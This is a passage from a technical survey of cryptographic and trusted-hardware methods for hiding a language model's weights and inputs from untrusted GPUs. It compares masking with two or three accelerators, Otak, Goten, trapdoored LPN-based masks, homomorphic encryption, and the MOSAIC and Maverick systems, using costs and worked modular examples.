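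Reusing R is harmless as long as nobody sees both W + R and R. The obstacle with one accelerator was the work of computing the unmasking term, and here the second accelerator does that work. The scheme also respects the key-length bound, since R is as long as the model. The key is just stored in the other accelerator instead of the enclave. (If the enclave generates R or r from a short seed, the secrecy becomes computational.)

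The separation has to cover traffic as well as memory. Someone who holds W + R and reads the answers dR on their way back to the enclave also knows d, so they can solve for R, just as they could solve for W from plain activations. The accelerator holding R must therefore send its answers to the enclave encrypted.

### What the second accelerator costs

The table gives the work for one token and the 14,336-by-4,096 matrix, with four bytes per number.

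| | Input mask only, one accelerator | Weight mask only, one accelerator | Both masks, two accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator multiplications | 58.7 million | 58.7 million | 117.4 million |
| Enclave's online work | 18,432 additions and subtractions | 58.7 million multiplications | 22,528 additions and subtractions |
| Traffic | 74 KB | 74 KB | 147 KB |
| Prepared terms | 4,096 numbers | None | 4,096 numbers |

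To hide the weights, the enclave does only 4,096 more subtractions than in Slalom. But the scheme keeps Slalom's offline work, so, like Slalom, it saves nothing on a machine that is busy all day.

If two organisations run the accelerators at different sites, half the traffic must cross a network. For this one matrix, that comes to 2.4 MB per token over 32 layers. The network also adds delay. A transformer layer has about four linear steps that must follow one another, so a 32-layer model needs about 128 round trips per token. At 5 milliseconds each, the enclave would wait 0.64 seconds per token.

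### A third machine instead of preparation

With a third accelerator, the enclave doesn't need to prepare anything. It gives accelerator i the matrix W + iR and the vector x + ir, for i = 1, 2 and 3. The answers are

yᵢ = xW + i(xR + rW) + i²rR.

With three answers and three unknown vectors, the enclave can solve for the one it wants: xW = 3y₁ − 3y₂ + y₃. In the example, the answers are (8, 7), (7, 7) and (9, 8), and the formula again gives (1, 8). Each accelerator alone still receives only uniformly random numbers.

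Research on *secure distributed matrix multiplication* studies how efficient such schemes can be when any ℓ of N machines may collude. Efficiency here means the *rate*, the amount of useful information divided by the amount the user downloads. *On the Capacity of Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (Chang and Tandon, 2018) proved that if one matrix is private and the other is public, the best possible rate is (N − ℓ)/N. With four machines and two colluders, for example, the user cuts the private matrix in half and mixes the halves with two random matrices. The four answers give four equations in four unknowns, two of which are useful, so the rate is 1/2.

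Chang and Tandon had a scheme for two private matrices but did not prove it was the best possible. With 16 machines and two colluders, its rate is 4/16, compared with 14/16 for one private matrix. *On the Capacity of Secure Distributed Batch Matrix Multiplication* (Jia and Jafar, 2019) showed that much of this gap was avoidable. It solved several cases, including one where the user knows the input but not the weights, which is the enclave's position if it has prepared nothing. In that case, with N machines and ℓ colluders, the best rate for long input vectors approaches (N − 2ℓ)/N when N > 2ℓ. The table applies the paper's results to single vectors of 14,336 entries.

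| Machines | Possible colluders | Best rate, input hidden | Best rate, input and weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/28,672 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 16 | 2 | 14/16 | 12/16 |

With three machines, hiding the weights as well as the input doubles the download. The increase is small when there are many machines and few of them collude, but it rises steeply as the number of colluders approaches half the total.

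With two machines and no preparation, the best possible rate is what the enclave would get by downloading W + R and R and doing the multiplication itself. Preparing rW raises the rate to 1/2, since the enclave then downloads two vectors to get one. Preparation also reduces the number of machines needed by one when only the input is secret. Slalom needs one accelerator, while DarKnight, which prepares nothing, needs at least two.

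The extra overhead depends on the shape of the matrices. Jia and Jafar found that the best rate for multiplying a column by a row is (N − ℓ)/N, even if both are secret. A linear layer is the opposite case because each number in its output is a sum over thousands of inputs.

*Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication with Precomputation* (Cartor, D'Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) studies a user who prepares only the products of masks with each other. In the three-accelerator formula, that product is rR. Once the enclave knows rR, only two unknown vectors remain, so two accelerators are enough. The enclave can do this preparation without access to W. More generally, the paper shows that such preparation keeps the data hidden when any fraction of the machines below 100% collude, whereas the limit without it is 50%. In one example, with four colluders and each matrix cut into four blocks, the number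 of machines needed falls from 36 to 28.

These results measure downloads and numbers of machines, but not the enclave's arithmetic. The enclave needs as many multiplications to compute rR as to compute rW.

### Otak: two clouds

In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues described Otak, which hides both the model and the input from two cloud providers. They ran it across Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS. Like the scheme with two accelerators, Otak draws one weight mask R per model and a new input mask r per query, but its enclaves do all their work before the query arrives.

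Both clouds store F = W − R, and each has a random share of R, of r and of the prepared product rR. The two shares of each add up to the true value. When both clouds receive d = x − r, they can use

xW = dF + dR + rF + rR.

Each cloud uses its shares to compute its part of the sum, and neither sees the total. For the non-linear step, the clouds add a shared random mask to the sum, reveal the masked sum to each other, and apply single-use keys that the enclaves made in advance. This technique, *function secret sharing*, gives each cloud a share of the next layer's input. Otak's secrecy is computational because it depends on these keys.

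The largest model in the tests was a 32-layer ResNet that classified small photographs. Each image required 60 MB of traffic between the clouds, compared with 6 GB for Delphi, a cryptographic system that leaves the weights readable to one server. Nawaz and colleagues estimated the cost of a thousand images at $10.68 for Otak and $301.71 for Delphi. A version of Otak that spreads key generation over enclaves from three manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's enclaves does not expose the keys, cost $55.94. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3%.

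Otak is cheaper to run than other cryptographic systems but can be slower, taking up to 10.2 times as long as Delphi. It also offers no speedup over enclaves alone, since Nawaz and colleagues cite an enclave-only system that adds less than 20% to the running time of an unprotected model. Otak's advantage over that system is that users have to trust less code, because its enclaves run 1,300 lines instead of 19,000.

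### Goten: training with hidden weights

*Goten* (2021), by Ng, Chow and colleagues, uses GPUs for speed and hides the weights during training as well as inference. Like DarKnight, Goten cannot rely on a stored rW during training, so it uses three servers that must not collude. Two have an enclave and a GPU, and the third needs only a GPU.

The third server's GPU generates a random vector u and a random matrix V and sends the product uV to the enclaves, which derive u and V from shared seeds. Each enclave gives its own GPU the masked values x − u and W − V, along with a random share of x and of W. The enclaves add the two GPUs' results to uV to get xW. No single GPU can recover x or W, but any two could by combining their data.

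Goten trained VGG11, an image model, on 196,733 images an hour, 6.84 times as many as an enclave-only system. Its linear layers ran 6.17 times as fast. The non-linear steps, which stay in the enclave, ran 8.02 times as fast, so part of the overall gain comes from better memory management. The overall figure combines measurements from different machines. Ng and colleagues timed the GPUs and the network on rented machines without working SGX protection, and timed the enclave's steps on a desktop computer with it.

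The Goten paper calculates that the system needs a connection of at least 100 megabits per second between servers to beat the enclave alone, and that the gain levels off at about 10 gigabits per second. It also estimates that removing the third server would double the running time, because the two enclaves would then have to prepare uV themselves.

### Servers that cheat

Otak assumes that both clouds follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. A dishonest host could add an error to an answer and watch whether the computation fails, which may reveal something about the hidden values. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VIGOR-DFA, a two-server design that puts a small trusted module beside each GPU. The modules generate masks and single-use keys on the spot and release output only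 after checking the GPUs' work.

These checks require every shared number to carry three secret tags, so each GPU does its linear algebra on four values instead of one. Using a performance model rather than a finished chip, Xue and colleagues estimate that BERT-Base would take 3.83 seconds per query on a local network, 2.7 times as long as an earlier design without protection against cheating. The security proof assumes that the adversary controls at most one of the two hosts, and it does not cover physical attacks.

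### When one person owns both machines

A device owner who has both accelerators can read W + R from one and R from the other, then recover the weights with a single subtraction and no queries. Buying the two chips from different manufacturers does not help, because the owner can still read both memories. A second GPU in the same device would therefore add no protection against the device owner that *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* assumes.

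If the two accelerators colluded, they would learn W but not x, because both receive the same vector d and r never leaves the enclave. In DarKnight, by contrast, the inputs are no longer guaranteed to stay private if all the accelerators collude, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. Collusion in the three-accelerator scheme would expose both W and x, because two accelerators that compare x + r with x + 2r can solve for x.

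If the developer instead kept R on its own server and the customer's device held W + R, the server would have to take part in every layer of every query. But the developer knows W, so its server could store W instead of R, receive d and return dW. The enclave would add rW, and the customer's accelerator would have nothing to do. The customer would also need a network connection for every token.

The two-accelerator scheme is therefore useful when neither operator is allowed to have the weights and the two have reasons not to collude. A company that rents from two competing clouds may be in that position, but it could not detect collusion, because copying a matrix leaves no trace in the protocol. An attacker who takes W + R this year and R next year also gets the weights, unless the enclave has replaced R in the meantime and both clouds have deleted their old copies.

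## Can a hardness assumption achieve what perfect secrecy cannot?

A dense random mask hides W perfectly, but the enclave can multiply by it no faster than by W. The enclave could instead build a mask R that looks random to everyone else but has a secret structure that lets the enclave compute xR quickly. It could then give W + R to a single accelerator, leave it there for as long as the model is in use, and quickly correct each answer by subtracting xR.

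Cryptographers call such an R a *trapdoored matrix*. In *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026) trace a weaker version to a 2016 thesis by Sotiraki. Two groups independently developed the current form in 2025.

The key-length bound doesn't rule out hiding the weights W with a matrix R that the enclave can multiply by quickly, because the bound assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible shortcut. The evidence that random matrices are slow to multiply by doesn't rule it out either, because the enclave chooses the fast method before generating R. The accelerator is still useful because the enclave has no shortcut for W.

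In *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2025) require that a small circuit can compute a trapdoored matrix's product with any vector exactly, and that no efficient program can distinguish the matrix from a uniformly random one. If R is such a matrix, then W + R also looks uniformly random, regardless of what W is or how much of it the adversary already knows. A public base model, which helped attackers remove the structured masks, therefore doesn't help them here. Refreshing the mask doesn't weaken the protection either, because two independent masks give two copies that both look random.

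### Low rank plus noise

The simplest construction adds a low-rank matrix to a sparse one:

R = AB + E.

A has k columns, B has k rows, and both are filled with random numbers. E is zero except in a fraction p of its entries, whose positions are random and secret. The mask from the earlier example modulo 11, with rows (4, 8) and (3, 10), has this form.

1. The enclave draws the column A = (1, 9) and the row B = (4, 8). Their product AB has rows (4, 8) and (3, 6).
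2. It adds 4 to the bottom-right entry, which gives R.
3. When x = (3, 4) arrives, it computes xA = 3 + 36 = 6, and then 6B = (2, 4).
4. It adds the effect of the noise, 4 × 4 = 5, to the second entry. The result is (2, 9), the same xR as before.

This saves no computation on a two-by-two matrix. On a large matrix, the enclave does k multiplications for each entry of the input and output, plus one for each non-zero entry of E.

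Zhou and colleagues broke masks of this form, a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one, but whether such an attack works depends on the rank and the amount of noise. Without the noise, nine times the first row of R minus the second would be zero. With it, the result is (0, 7). An adversary who combines the rows of W + R in the same way gets a correct value for the first column and a wrong one for the second, and cannot tell which is correct. With rank k, cancelling the low-rank part generally takes k + 1 rows, and a single noisy entry among them makes the result wrong. The published masks had low rank and changed about one weight in 50,000, so almost every such combination was free of noise.

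#### The assumption and its parameters

The security of R rests on *learning parity with noise* (LPN). Someone picks a secret vector s of k numbers. The adversary receives many random vectors aᵢ, each with a number

bᵢ = aᵢ·s + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random non-zero number. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell the numbers bᵢ from random ones. Each column of R is a list of such numbers, with the rows of A as the aᵢ and a column of B as s. (LPN even lets the adversary see A, which the enclave keeps to itself.)

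Without noise, k equations would be enough to solve for s. With noise, the adversary can still pick k equations and solve them, which works if all k are error-free. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir note that LPN is easy to break when p is about (log k)/k, since a modest number of attempts is then enough. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, likewise warn that LPN's security "does not degrade gracefully", because sampling equations and solving them works once pk falls to 1 or below.

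These requirements limit how much work the enclave can save on the 14,336-by-4,096 matrix from Llama-3-8B. For example, setting k = 487 and making one entry in six noisy holds the chance of a clean pick to 2⁻¹²⁸. The enclave then does about 9 million multiplications for AB and 9.8 million for E. The total of 19 million is about a third of the 58.7 million needed for a dense mask, and better attacks would require larger parameters.

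The construction saves a larger share of the work on larger matrices. If k is about √n, the work for an n-by-n matrix grows as n^1.5 instead of n². Vaikuntanathan and Zamir reduce it to nearly n by building A and B recursively from smaller trapdoored matrices. But their aim was to speed up ordinary algorithms that use random matrices, and they point out that such algorithms are not adversarial. A device owner trying to recover the weights is an adversary, so parameters that suit those algorithms may be too weak for hiding weights.

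### Cheaper shortcuts

Benhamouda, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes*, study how a client can store an encrypted matrix on a server and multiply by it while keeping only a short key. One of their masks is

R = HE,

where H is a public matrix with about twice as many columns as rows, and E is secret and sparse. Each column of R is then a sum of about 100 columns of H, secretly chosen and multiplied by random numbers. *Dual LPN*, an equivalent form of the LPN assumption, says that such sums look random.

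Multiplying by H must be fast for this to save work, and the fast method can be public. Benhamouda and colleagues suggest choosing H to be a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of one another, or one taken from an error-correcting code with a fast encoder. The enclave computes xH by the fast method and then multiplies by E. For the Llama matrix, E has about 100 non-zero entries in each of its 4,096 columns, or about 410,000 in all.

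Braverman, Jain and Newman study a different shortcut, proposed by Sotiraki. The enclave starts from the identity matrix, picks two rows at random, adds a random multiple of one to the other, and repeats. It keeps the list of steps secret. To multiply a vector by the finished matrix, the enclave replays the steps on the vector, and each step takes one multiplication and one addition. Braverman et al. conjecture that a number of steps proportional to n(log n)² makes an n-by-n matrix look random. Up to about n log n steps are too few, because some rows may never have changed, and a simple test on the rows detects this.

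| Mask R | Secrecy depends on | Enclave's multiplications per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dense random | No assumption | 58.7 million |
| Low rank plus noise | LPN | At least 19 million |
| HE | Dual LPN for the chosen H | 0.4 million, plus the fast step |
| Row additions | A conjecture from 2026 | About 1.1 million |

(The last figure covers the matrix with four square blocks and assumes that the unknown constant in the conjecture is 1.)

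If the enclave's CPU did the 410,000 multiplications at the rate Saini and colleagues measured for dense multiplications, it would take half a millisecond instead of 70 milliseconds. Scattered memory accesses and the fast step would add to that time, but the enclave would still save most of its work.

The drawback is that the assumption is less familiar. Braverman and colleagues warn that extra structure in codes has often made attacks possible. Their own construction has a proof that any small set of matrix entries, chosen in advance, becomes almost uniformly random after enough steps, which rules out attacks that use only a few entries. But the proof needs a field with at least (5000n)^(6n²) elements, a number with over 700 million digits when n = 4,096. Actual systems use primes of 24 to 31 bits, for which the claim is still a conjecture.

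Some of these matrices also have inverses that are fast to multiply by. The row additions do, because the enclave can undo them in reverse order, and *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (2026) gets the same property from a version of LPN based on polynomials. An enclave could then mask a square W by giving the accelerator WQ and multiplying each answer by Q⁻¹. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ was the step that made a repaired *Amulet* too slow. If W is invertible and Q looks like a random invertible matrix, then WQ also looks like one.

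### Masking the inputs as well

The activations still need masks, or the adversary could solve for W from x and xW. With a trapdoored R, the enclave can mask both weights and activations using one accelerator. It sends d = x − r and receives dW + dR. It then uses the trapdoor to compute dR quickly, subtracts it, and adds rW, which it has prepared as in Slalom, to get xW.

Slalom still requires a full offline multiplication by W for every mask r. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for models with public weights. Like Carnival, it builds r from a few vectors on a public list, but its list has more vectors than each vector has entries, so no fixed combination of entries cancels every mask. Carnival's masks can be cancelled this way, a flaw that *Maverick* also points out. To get rW, the client looks up each chosen vector's product with W in a table and adds the products.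 For a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix, masking, unmasking and checking the result took the client 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for doing the multiplication itself.

The trick doesn't transfer easily to secret weights. The table of products determines W, so it must also be secret, and it is larger than W. Merbaum and colleagues already call the client's storage a key bottleneck. A small enclave could store the table outside in encrypted form and fetch the entries it needs, but the device owner would see which ones it fetched. The mask would then lie in the span of about a hundred known vectors, leaving all the other dimensions of the activation exposed.

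#### An encrypted matrix and a short key

Benhamouda and colleagues remove the need for rW. Their main protocol adds redundant rows to W and redundant entries to x so that the random part of x cancels. In the running example modulo 11, where W has rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), it works as follows.

1. Offline, the enclave draws a secret matrix T with rows (1, 8) and (3, 3). It computes TW, which has rows (3, 2) and (5, 7), and places these below the rows of W.
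2. It adds a trapdoored mask R with rows (4, 8), (3, 10), (7, 6) and (9, 1). The accelerator stores the sum, with rows (6, 2), (10, 0), (10, 8) and (3, 8).
3. For x = (3, 4), the enclave draws b = (2, 5) and forms the longer vector (x − bT, b) = (8, 6, 2, 5).
4. It splits this into the blocks (8, 6) and (2, 5), multiplies them by the secret random numbers 3 and 2, and sends (2, 7) and (4, 10).
5. The accelerator multiplies each block by the two matching rows and returns (5, 4) and (4, 2).
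6. The enclave divides these by 3 and 2 to get (9, 5) and (2, 1), which add up to (0, 6). It subtracts the effect of R, which is (10, 9), and gets (1, 8).

The terms containing b cancel in (x − bT)W + bTW = xW, so the answer is correct. The enclave never needs rW, or even W, and it can regenerate T and R from a short key.

The random factors in step 4 prevent the owner from using linear algebra to recover T. Without them, an owner who repeated a query could subtract one long vector from the other, cancelling x and leaving (−b′T, b′) for some b′. A few such differences would reveal T.

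For rows of 10,000 entries, Benhamouda and colleagues estimate that the server needs 1.25 times the storage and computation of an unprotected product. The traffic is 177 times smaller than the matrix. This is still a lot of traffic for a language model, because the server returns a separate result for each block. The ratio implies roughly 56 returned numbers for every number in the answer. At that rate, the Llama matrix would need about 1 MB of traffic per token in each layer, compared with 74 KB for Slalom's masks.

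#### How firm is the new assumption?

Hiding the inputs this way depends on an assumption from a family called *learning subspace with noise*. Unlike LPN, which concerns one noisy vector from a public code, this family concerns many disturbed vectors from a secret code. The original version replaces some of the vectors with random ones. An attack credited to Ran Raz breaks it in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial, by looking for a low-degree polynomial that is zero on every vector from the code. Benhamouda and colleagues introduced the version with scaled blocks, and the best attack they know on it takes far longer.

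Their assumption lets the adversary choose the inputs, as a device owner can, but their analysis of attacks sets every input to zero. They know of no attack that gains from choosing inputs, though they have not proved that none exists. They also give a version that relies only on standard LPN, but it is much less efficient at practical sizes.

### Homomorphic encryption of the weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If the enclave encrypts each weight once, the accelerator can multiply the encrypted weights by the entries of x, add the results, and return an encrypted xW. The encrypted weights can stay on the accelerator for any number of queries, because only the enclave can decrypt the answers.

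The basic method is close to the LPN mask. Under learning with errors (LWE), the accelerator would hold something like

100W + AB + E,

where every entry of E is non-zero but small. Suppose a weight of 7 has a mask of 58 and noise of 2, so that the accelerator stores 760. It multiplies this by x = 3 and returns 2,280. The enclave subtracts 3 × 58 to get 2,106, rounds to the nearest hundred and reads off 21. A can be public, so the accelerator can compute xA as well, and the enclave only has to multiply the k resulting numbers by B. With k = 1,024, this takes 4.2 million multiplications for the Llama matrix.

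The rounding works only while x is small. An activation under a one-time pad can be any number up to the modulus, and multiplying the noise by a number that large would make the error too big to round away. The enclave could split the padded activation into small digits and send them separately, but this would give the accelerator more work. LPN noise doesn't cause this problem, because the enclave can locate it and remove it exactly. Halevi describes a simpler combination in a set of slides: encrypt the input homomorphically, give the server W + R as if it were a public matrix, and subtract xR afterwards. If R has a trapdoor, the subtraction takes little computation.

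The slowdown from homomorphic encryption depends heavily on the task. Cryptographers have reduced it to between 4 and 12 times for multiplying two large square matrices, compared with ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Generating text mostly involves multiplying a matrix by one vector at a time, so the overhead is spread over less work. Benhamouda and colleagues say that recent homomorphic methods for this are significantly slower than their protocol, even when the matrix is not secret.

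Running a whole transformer without an enclave means the non-linear steps also have to run on encrypted data. Forough and colleagues (2026) put the slowdown from cryptographic protection at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, the 240 tokens a second that Saini and colleagues got from an unprotected Llama-3-8B would fall to between 2.4 tokens a second and one token every 42 seconds. Running the non-linear steps inside an enclave avoids part of this slowdown.

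#### Structured lattices

Fast homomorphic schemes mostly rest on *structured lattices*. They use a version of LWE in which the matrix A comes from polynomial multiplication, so a few random numbers determine all of A and fast polynomial methods apply. An attacker may be able to exploit the same structure.

Homomorphic encryption also needs room for noise to grow during the computation, so its modulus is usually much larger relative to the noise than in ML-KEM, the lattice-based US standard for exchanging keys. A larger ratio makes lattice problems easier to solve, so an attack could break a homomorphic scheme without breaking ML-KEM. Plain LWE has no polynomial structure for an attacker to exploit, but it is slower and needs larger keys.

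The LPN masks are not based on lattices, so an attack on lattices would not apply to them directly. However, the polynomial versions of LPN have a similar kind of structure, which is a reason to prefer a less structured H where the enclave has the resources to use one.

The server's owner can easily copy the masked weights W + R and keep them until someone breaks the hardness assumption. The protection therefore has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing, which for most models is probably a few years.

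### Has anyone built such a system?

At least one system, MOSAIC, hides both a large language model's weights and its input from the accelerators in this way. Merbaum and colleagues compare it with Maverick, which appeared at about the same time. MOSAIC relies on both LWE and LPN. It adds Gaussian noise to the computation, so its answers are occasionally wrong, and it does not check whether the accelerators computed correctly.

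The comparison ran Qwen2.5-72B on NVIDIA H200 GPUs with a fast direct link. MOSAIC's trusted side spent 43 milliseconds on each token, compared with 19 to 27 milliseconds for Maverick's. At that speed, MOSAIC could not have generated a single stream of text faster than 23 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast accelerators. Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC while using one untrusted GPU instead of three, though this excludes the time needed to prepare Maverick's masks. The two systems also offer different security guarantees, since Maverick's accelerator can read the weights.

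In this setting the trusted side is also a data-centre GPU, running in an enclave, and it offloads work to untrusted GPUs to increase throughput. The result has little bearing on phones or desktops, where the enclave is a slow CPU with limited memory.

Rounding now looks like a minor obstacle. Maverick converts weights and activations to whole numbers modulo a 31-bit prime, then returns to ordinary decimals between multiplications to keep the numbers from growing. This changed *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. GPUs can do the modular arithmetic using their built-in integer operations.

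Memory is a harder problem. Developers often shrink weights to 8 bits or fewer, but a masked weight can be any number up to the prime and looks random, so no one can compress it. At four bytes each, the masked weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up about 290 GB, compared with 72 GB at 8 bits. A GPU that generates one token at a time spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so reading four times as much data can cut its speed to nearly a quarter.

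Every matrix multiplication also needs a round trip between the enclave and the accelerator, so Merbaum and colleagues recommend their private mode only where the two have a low-latency link. An enclave on the same board as its accelerator has a short path, but masking, unmasking and moving data still took nearly all the time in the column-mixing prototype that Zhou and colleagues timed. A trapdoored mask reduces the enclave's multiplications but leaves most of that other work.
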